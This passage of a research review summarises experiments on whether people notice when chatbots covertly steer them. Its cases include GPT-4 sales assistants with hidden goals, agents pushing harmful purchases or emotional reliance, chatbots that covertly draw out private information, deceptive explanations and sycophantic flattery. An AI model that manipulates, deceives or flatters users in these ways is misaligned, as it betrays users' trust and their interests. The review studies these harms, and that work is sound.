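The bookshop's customers might still have bought the sponsored books if more of them had noticed the steering. The main evidence for this is an older and simpler experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). In it, 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one of the novels subtly, without lying, and which one it favoured varied at random.

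The assistant changed its reasons to suit each customer. It recommended *Norwegian Wood* to a customer who liked character-driven stories, on the grounds that the book was one. When another customer preferred fantasy and crime, it admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy but still recommended *Norwegian Wood*, as a "refreshing contrast". Each argument sounds reasonable alone, and each customer heard only one.

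About 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 96.3% of those named the right book. That share is far higher than in the bookshop, and much of the difference comes from the experiment's design. Werner and colleagues had told participants that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books, which would bring a sales motive to mind. They also offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. Having only two books made the push easier to see, since the assistant mentioned the favoured one about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. It also gave participants an even chance of guessing the favoured book. Because there was no honest assistant, "yes" was always the correct answer, so the 61% may include people who would have suspected any chatbot.

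The steering worked on many of those who recognised it. About 68% of all participants chose the book that the assistant was promoting, where 50% would mean that it had no influence. The effect was somewhat larger among people who had not noticed the steering, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that warns users about manipulation, cites this experiment as a reason to treat detecting manipulation and resisting it as separate challenges.

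It is less certain that these people recognised the steering and gave in to it. Participants chose a book before they were asked about steering, so some may have recognised it only when asked. Others may have recognised the sales pitch and found it persuasive anyway, which is reasonable when both novels are well liked and the seller's arguments are mostly true. The purchase was also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to gain by resisting.

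Having real money at stake may not protect people either. ProMarket describes a laboratory experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep whatever was left. Those who relied on a chatbot's advice tended to spend more than those who used ordinary search, without getting better quality. But only one of the three chatbots had instructions to steer shoppers towards expensive products, so the extra spending does not by itself show that a hidden goal influenced them.

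The warned shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop provide a better test of whether knowledge protects people, because they learned about the promotion before they chose. Of these shoppers, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used the persuading chatbot without a warning or labels. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 15 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The two groups also came from separate studies that recruited a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. The warning and labels may have helped more than the 5.7-point difference suggests, but even a 15-point reduction would have left about 46% of shoppers choosing a sponsored book, roughly twice the rate on the search page.

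## Experiments with harmful advice and with outright lies

In the bookshop experiments, a shopper who was successfully steered ended up with a dull novel at worst. Other researchers have given chatbots goals that clearly conflict with the user's interests, such as selling a product that may not exist or making a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot. These goals might be easier to detect, because users can check the advice against their own needs, or harder, because someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend does not expect anybody to profit from the answer.

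### Advice that works against the user

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three scenarios each, either about purchases or about emotional problems. In the purchase scenarios, participants played a user who had a budget and a list of requirements and wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a website for buying clothes. Only one of the four options suited that user. Another looked like a scam: it had a low price and few or no reviews, and was sold only by pre-order. A third cost more than the budget allowed, and a fourth was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription. The emotional scenarios were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The good option was to tackle the problem, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

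Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of winning the user over to one of the harmful options. According to its prompt, it would earn 100 points for succeeding, 50 for winning the user over to either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

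| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
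| Shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

One version of the paper gives two figures for harmful shifts in purchases with the neutral assistant, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The effect sizes in the results fit the lower figure, and the steering is large whichever figure is used. The count also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted ended up worse off.

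The rows on ulterior motives are this experiment's closest measure of whether participants noticed a hidden agenda. The researchers asked for overall impressions, without asking about hidden motives, and counted the people who mentioned them. This avoids planting a suspicion, but it misses anyone who was suspicious and wrote about something else, so the true rates of noticing were probably higher.

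Unlike the sales experiments with books, this one included an assistant without a hidden goal. None of the roughly 40 people who discussed purchases with it mentioned an ulterior motive, so everyone who mentioned one unprompted about a shopping assistant was right. With so few people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the emotional scenarios, the differences between the three assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.41), so there is no good evidence that people could tell them apart. Campbell and Kirmani's account predicts this, since a motive to sell comes to mind more easily than a motive to make someone blame themselves.

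The tactics may have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to spot. About 11 people mentioned one after discussing purchases with the assistant that had the tactics, compared with about 5 for the assistant that had only a goal, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The tactics did not increase harmful choices. They shifted people's ratings of the options somewhat more in the purchase scenarios and less in the emotional ones.

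A user can suspect a shopping assistant of having an ulterior motive and still find its comparison of fitness trackers helpful. For purchases with the tactic-equipped assistant, the share of participants who found it helpful and the share who mentioned an ulterior motive add up to more than 100%, so a few people must have done both. Sabour and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation.

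Participants could see the user's budget and requirements on the screen, which was most of what they needed to catch the bad advice. A tracker that exceeds the budget is a poor recommendation whatever the assistant's reasons. But participants were spending imaginary money for an imaginary person, and may have checked less carefully than they would have for themselves. They also could not have inferred a hidden goal from bad advice alone, because participants who talked to the neutral assistant also shifted to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the purchase scenarios. Sabour and colleagues suggest this may reflect biases in the model itself.

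### Influence without recognisable tactics

Two larger studies suggest that manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency or appeals to guilt, are only weakly related to whether a conversation influences people. Most advice about spotting manipulation tells people to look for these tactics, which works only if the conversations that influence people are also the ones that contain them.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The paper's classification of manipulation, PUPPET, sorts cases first by how well the agent conceals its influence, which weaknesses it exploits and whether it tailors its approach to the person, and then by whether the influence is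 wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) later drew on this work for an interface that exposes manipulative tactics.

About two-thirds of the participants talked to an agent with a hidden goal, either harmful or prosocial. On loneliness, for example, the harmful agent encouraged emotional reliance on the AI, and the prosocial agent encouraged people to look for support offline. The remaining participants talked to an assistant instructed to give balanced pros and cons. Half of the agents of each kind also received a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances.

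Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For the question about investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The table shows the average belief shift in points. For agents with a hidden goal, a positive number means that participants' beliefs moved towards that goal.

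| Agent | Without user profile | With user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden goal | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial hidden goal | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| No hidden goal | 3.45 | −0.50 |

The harmful agents moved people by about ten points, while the prosocial agents had no effect distinguishable from zero. Shen and colleagues suspect this is because many participants already believed what the prosocial agent wanted them to believe. The user profile made no significant difference. The paper also reports a pooled average of 5.83 points for all the agents with hidden goals, but the group averages produce that figure only if movement against the prosocial goals counts as positive, so the separate group averages are more informative.

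The average effect of ten points is clear, but it is small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose one person talked to a harmful agent and another to a neutral assistant, and we knew only how far each had moved. Assuming a bell curve, guessing that the person who moved further had talked to the harmful agent would be right about 61% of the time. Users therefore learn little about an agent's goal by noticing that they have changed their minds.

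Shen and colleagues then checked whether they could tell from the text of the conversations whose beliefs had shifted. They had GPT-4o score all the conversations with measures from earlier research, including yes-or-no tests for manipulation and ratings of truthfulness and fairness. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the belief shift, and only weakly (0.137). The other eight scores all had correlations within 0.05 of zero. The correlations are weak partly because people's ratings on a 100-point scale vary for many reasons, and GPT-4o may also have scored the tactics badly. But people whose conversations contained a recognisable tactic were evidently no more likely to have changed their beliefs.

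When the researchers instead gave four models the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second, the predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The models may have achieved part of this correlation from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

The second study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), was ten times larger. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to a model with a covert goal. For half of these participants, the model was told to use specific manipulative cues,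 such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, it was given the goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

An automated judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the first model's replies about public policy and in 8.8% of the second's. The two models did not differ significantly on any public policy outcome, although the first should have been much more effective if the cues accounted for most of the persuasion. Both were better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to say they would sign a petition. On investments, the first model was better than the second at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing a view or getting people to stake a cash bonus on their decision.

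Supplements were the exception. On that topic, the model told to use cues reversed more preferences than the other model or the cards did, and the model told not to deceive strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. Tactics can therefore matter, but how much they matter depends on the subject and may also depend on the country. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most research on whether people notice AI steering uses British and American volunteers.

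The comparison with cards understates the steering in one respect, because the cards were also one-sided. Since both models had a covert goal, the experiment cannot measure whether people can tell a model with a covert goal from one without. It does show why a user who watches for emotional pressure would have difficulty, because more than nine in ten of the second model's replies contained none of the eight cues the judge looked for, yet on public policy that model was about as persuasive as the other.

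### When the agent wants information

An agent's goal can also be to obtain information, rather than to influence a choice or a belief. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built chatbots that helped with an ordinary task while covertly drawing out private information. Software estimated how intrusive each exchange was likely to seem and rewrote replies that might reveal the aim. In a study with 84 people, the most effective version obtained the kind of information it sought in 73.3% of cases. Chatbots that used persuasive strategies obtained such targeted information roughly three times as often as those that relied on stealthy conversation alone.

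Participants did not detect the manipulation, and they rated the chatbots that used it as more empathetic and trustworthy. Many assumed the questions were necessary for good advice.

That explanation is usually correct. A good adviser on diet asks about illnesses, and a good adviser on budgeting asks about income. Someone looking for a sales motive can compare how the assistant describes rival products, but here the only clue is a question that an honest assistant might also have asked. A user can check whether the answer changes the advice. If an assistant asks where the user works and then recommends the same restaurants it would have recommended anyway, the question had some other purpose, or none. Few people keep track of this during a conversation, and Zhang and colleagues' participants had no particular reason to, since they had an ordinary task to finish.

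### Why people rarely catch a liar

The steering described so far has relied mostly on emphasis and selection. Decades of research on human liars give little reason to think that outright lies are easier to catch. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

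In signal detection terms, the hit rate was 47% and the false-alarm rate was 39%, which gives a d′ of about 0.20. This is close to the rough figure for shoppers facing the bookshop's concealing chatbot. Such judgements are almost useless where lies are rare. If 5% of statements were lies, only about 6% of accusations made at these average rates would be correct.

One reason is that liars show few reliable signs of lying. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) reviewed 158 possible signs and found that most had only a weak link with lying or none. Averting one's gaze, which many people regard as the classic sign, is one of the useless signs.

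Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, adds a second reason. According to the theory, people normally accept a statement without considering whether it is a lie, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to deceive, a nervous manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Levine considers this sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could hold a conversation while checking every sentence. When people do uncover lies, they mostly do so later, through evidence or a confession rather than by watching the liar.

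A chatbot provides few of these triggers. It has no obvious motive, it never sounds nervous, and a current model can keep a story consistent through a long conversation. The remaining triggers are facts the user already knows and warnings from other sources. The theory also fits the results of Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, where hardly anyone volunteered a suspicion.

Asking participants "Is this statement true?" switches off their default to truth, so the experiment measures how accurately people judge statements when they are on their guard. An ordinary user, who has not been asked the question, will probably do worse.

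### Judging false statements by language models

People who are alert to possible falsehoods can spot them well if they know the subject. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge tweets about topics such as vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. Participants correctly classified about 89% of GPT-3's false tweets and 84% of its true ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2, more than ten times the figure for detecting lies told by people. They also correctly classified 92% of the false tweets written by people.

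The contrast with Bond and DePaulo's 54% is mainly because participants could check the claims against what they already knew, such as that the Earth is not flat. In a typical lie-detection experiment, a stranger describes a film they may not have seen, and the judge has no facts to compare the story with. Participants would have had the same problem with a false claim about a fitness tracker's battery. GPT-3 was also far weaker than today's models, and it wrote single tweets, so it could not respond to objections.

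Explanations make false claims harder to reject. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge news headlines with the help of an AI system that was sometimes deceptive. Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones. They also raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. Participants found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, but a capable model can avoid invalid logic, and checking whether an argument is valid does not reveal a false premise.

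In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o talk with participants about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, arguing either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A user's good opinion of an assistant is also poor evidence of its honesty, because participants rated the version that promoted the conspiracy more favourably, much as Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbots that were extracting their information.

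These experiments measure whether people accept a claim, which is different from judging whether the speaker is trying to deceive them. A person may reject a false statement about vaccines but assume it was a mistake, which is often a reasonable assumption with a language model. To identify a hidden goal, they would have to notice that the errors all favour the same conclusion.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity* reports an experiment with 786 people in which participants could not distinguish AI teammates from human ones. Recognizing an AI is a different skill from inferring its goals, but both involve judging a speaker by how they talk, and a fluent model can adopt almost any way of talking.

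### Steering with true statements only

An agent that never lies can still have a hidden goal. Werner and colleagues' bookselling assistant steered many of its customers even though it was told not to lie. Akbulut and colleagues' second model had similar instructions, although such instructions do not guarantee that every sentence was true.

Forbidding an agent to say false things restrains it more for some goals than for others. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less able to promote conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. Few good facts support a conspiracy theory. But an agent can make a strong case for either of two popular novels, or for either a safe fund or a risky one, using only true statements. Many commercial goals can be pursued in the same way.

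Against such an agent, fact-checking finds nothing wrong, and the only evidence of steering is the agent's choice of facts.

The value of that evidence depends heavily on what the reader already knows. Suppose an assistant mentions four of ten relevant facts about a supplement, all true and all favourable. An assistant with a hidden goal of selling the supplement would always do this. One that picked four facts at random would do it 2.4% of the time if five of the ten facts were favourable, and 60% of the time if nine were. If 5% of assistants have the hidden goal and the rest pick at random, a reader who knows that five of the facts are favourable should put the chance of a hidden goal at about 69%. A reader who knows that nine are favourable should put it at only about 8%. A reader who knows nothing about supplements cannot tell which calculation applies. Real advisers also leave out facts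 that are irrelevant to the person asking, so in practice even a well-informed reader would have weaker evidence.

A user can make up for some missing knowledge by asking about the drawbacks of a recommendation. An agent that is free to lie can deny that there are any, but a truthful one has to name them or avoid the question, and an evasive answer is a clue. But the agent can still steer the user by admitting a drawback and continuing to recommend the same thing, as Werner and colleagues' assistant did with the fantasy reader.

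## Experiments on whether users recognise sycophancy

Nearly all the steering described so far began with an instruction that somebody wrote, but sycophancy can come from training alone, in which case users have no seller or campaigner to suspect. They may also want what a sycophantic model gives them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to shout at their sister usually hopes to hear yes, whereas few shoppers hope to hear that a particular novel is the best.

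Agreement is often correct. If a user's sister crashed the user's car and lied about it, an honest adviser might take the user's side too. A reply is sycophantic only if the model would have written much the same thing to a user who was in the wrong, and nobody can tell that from the reply alone. To find out, the user would have to tell the story again from the sister's side.

A model can flatter people by contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong", to which the model answers "You did what's right for you".

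Sycophancy is common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. A preprint with the same title (Cheng,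 Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported both experiments, which had 1,604 participants in total. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies, on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
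| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The published version added an experiment in which the researchers told 801 participants either that a person had written the reply or that an AI had. Sycophantic replies again made participants feel more in the right (+1.55) and less willing to repair the conflict (−1.04), whether the replies were attributed to a person or an AI.

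These differences overstate the effect of an ordinary sycophantic chatbot compared with an impartial one, because the other model in the live conversations was instructed to condemn the user. The participants' own conflicts also had no agreed verdict, so the sycophantic model may sometimes have been right to side with the user.

The best evidence on recognition comes from participants' free-text comments about the models. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", or said that it gave an honest assessment. The researchers found no detectable difference in how often users of the two models made such remarks. Both models were instructed to take a fixed view of the user's behaviour, so these descriptions were inaccurate for both. However, the researchers did not ask directly about flattery, and some participants may have noticed it without mentioning it.

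Sycophancy may also influence people more when they believe an adviser is objective. In the added experiment, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

### Which chatbot seems biased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Some chatbots validated participants' opinions and others challenged them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as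 highly biased.

Participants reasonably called the disagreeable chatbots biased, since those chatbots were meant to argue against the user, but they were mistaken in judging the sycophantic ones unbiased. People seem to judge bias relative to their own views, so a chatbot that agrees with them appears unbiased. Anyone who used perceived bias to identify the sycophantic chatbot would therefore pick the disagreeable one.

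Rathje and colleagues also found that two parts of sycophancy had different effects. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, while the one-sided selection of facts made users' attitudes more extreme and certain. Users who look for compliments as a sign of sycophancy are therefore looking for the part that changes their attitudes less.

The effects on attitudes came from chatbots built to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

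### Liking a model and failing to see that it flatters

As with Sabour and colleagues' shopping assistants, a high rating does not show that users failed to notice anything. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) illustrates how little we can learn from ratings by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic version was told to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no such instructions.

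| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated challenges | Cleared both parties to the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The personas had about the same knowledge but responded differently when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. In those cases, the hard-sycophantic persona ended up with the correct answer less than a tenth of the time. The last column comes from 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. In most pairs, the hard-sycophantic persona told each side that it was not at fault.

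Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the personas. They rated the objective persona lowest. Its average for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It also scored lower on satisfaction than each of the others, and lower on trust than the baseline. The other three personas did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the ratings did not distinguish the one that would abandon almost any fact under pressure from the other two.

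Participants had no opportunity to see that happen, though, because they were discussing opinions, and the accuracy figures come from factual questions put to the model separately. The prompts also did not separate agreement from warmth, so people may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its independence. In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

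A user who gives a sycophantic model a top rating may, for example, think it is impartial, notice the flattery and enjoy it, or notice the praise and think it deserved. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) helps somewhat to distinguish these possibilities. In the study, 500 people discussed a personal problem with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic model, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that their model gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.

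Many people evidently enjoy a sycophantic model's company but don't rate its advice above that of other models. They can also describe its behaviour when asked. In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate how much their assigned model validated and challenged them, and the ratings confirmed that the models behaved as intended.

A user who reports that a model was validating has taken only a first step towards recognising sycophancy, because a person who was in the right would also describe an honest adviser as validating. Experiments could test recognition more directly by asking users, "Would it have agreed with you if you had said the opposite?"

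### Two chatbots side by side

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether users recognise sycophancy. The researchers recruited 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student debugged two programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed the student's misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

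With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that a full set of repairs would have brought. With the more sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. Students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates, but the more sycophantic one led them further in the wrong direction. One student spent several turns repairing irrelevant code that the chatbot had supplied to support a mistaken idea.

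Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students could describe any differences between the two chatbots. Twelve said they had noticed none. Five mentioned something else, such as the depth of the explanations, the formatting or the tone. Only seven described anything related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot reinforced their ideas or offered few alternatives. With so few participants, the true share of students who would describe something related to sycophancy could be between about 15% and 49%. Every student used one chatbot of each kind, so the study doesn't show how many would have described a difference between two identical chatbots.

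Many of the students who did sense a difference thought they had caused it themselves. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Even a student who noticed that one chatbot "just validated my ideas" said their own prompting might have been the cause.

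These explanations are partly correct, which helps to explain their appeal. What a sycophantic chatbot writes does depend on what the user has written. Someone who gets a poor answer after a poor question can blame the question, and so has no reason to look for another explanation. In a shop, by contrast, an assistant that promotes the same book whatever the customer says produces a pattern that the customer did not create.

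The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but gave the less sycophantic one higher marks for helping them consider other ideas. They also correctly believed that their program had improved more with it. Some of them had therefore noticed an effect of the sycophancy without recognising that sycophancy was the cause.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

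Even a perfectly logical person can be misled if they are mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its replies, so these failures need not come from vanity or carelessness.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that they were in the right in a quarrel. An honest adviser would say "you were right" 80% of the time if they were and 20% of the time if they were not. On hearing it, the user should raise the probability to 80%:

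0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose the adviser is a flatterer who says "you were right" every time:

0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The user should stay at 50%, because the AI would have said the same thing either way.

The table extends the example to several conversations, and the flatterer agrees with the user in each one. An honest adviser is assumed to judge the matter afresh each time. One user believes the flatterer is an honest adviser. Another starts with even odds on whether the adviser is honest or a flatterer, and assesses the adviser's honesty and the matter itself together.

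| Agreements in a row | Trusting user: "I was right" | Unsure user: "I was right" | Unsure user: "It is a flatterer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 94% | 61% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% | 95% |

The trusting user becomes almost certain without any evidence. The unsure user is misled slightly at first but then recovers, because an honest adviser would hardly ever agree ten times in a row.

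*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a more general account, in which the chatbot supplies examples instead of verdicts. A user sees initial data, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h*. An impartial chatbot would reply with a new example, d₁, drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws d₁ from the world as it would be if h* were true. The user does not know this and updates as if the example were impartial.

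Averaged over the hypotheses that users might bring and the examples they might receive, the result is:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in each hypothesis across a large group of such users would not change. The new examples cannot move the group towards the truth because they reflect only what the users already thought. But each user sees one confirming example after another and grows surer of their own guess.

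Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both that guess and the real rule, so it cannot show that the guess is wrong.

When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when it chose sets to fit their guess. When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which numbers to show, only 5.9% found the rule, and participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random sets, which was appropriate for the majority who still had the wrong rule.

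The comparison with random sets is slightly uncertain, because 16% of the people who saw them gave no final confidence rating, versus 2% of those who saw confirming sets. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the standard model may not have had the goal of pleasing users. It may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, and checked it in the most obvious way. The effect on the user is the same, and there is no flattering tone to help the user notice it.

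### Users who know that a chatbot may flatter

The unsure user in the table avoided being misled because the chatbot agreed every time, which made its flattery easier to recognise. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect, since each honest criticism gives the user some reason to trust it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a user and a sycophantic chatbot. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot has two relevant pieces of evidence. With a probability equal to its rate of sycophancy, it reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, which it may have invented. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The researchers ran 10,000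 conversations at each rate and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

For a user who assumed the chatbot was impartial, this happened more often as sycophancy increased, reaching half of all conversations when the chatbot flattered every time. For a user who knew how the chatbot worked but had to infer its rate of sycophancy, it happened much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%. At rates of 60% and above, it became less frequent because the user soon detected the flattery and stopped relying on the replies.

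Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced but did not remove the danger to the user who assumed it was impartial. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more effective against the informed user than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

The remaining risk to the simulated informed user is small. A user who starts with even odds and whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny rate affects many people when a billion use chatbots. Real users also know far less than the simulated one, and a warning label could hardly teach them the chatbot's exact strategy. Suspicion is not always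 enough either. Chandra and colleagues cite two men who developed outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations and carried on even after they came to suspect flattery.

The strongest evidence that people can cope with ordinary sycophancy comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It nevertheless brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected it to drive them further apart.

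This does not contradict the experiment with number rules. A chatbot that gives more arguments for the user's view than against it still gives some against, and the user can learn something new from those, whereas participants who saw only confirming numbers never saw a counterexample. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and discount it. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, it brought participants with opposing views together less, but it still did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

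Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain likewise found that making a standard model more sycophantic did not increase approval. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did prefer sycophancy, but the alternative was a model that told people they were wrong. Users may like about as much agreement as current models already provide.

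People can discount flattery without being able to identify it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot did more to move people away from their initial leanings if they used AI at least weekly, as one would expect if experience teaches people how much agreement to ignore. Among the 24 students in Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy similarly did less damage to the beliefs of those who used chatbots often, but these students were no more likely than the others to notice it.

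## What users notice in deployed systems

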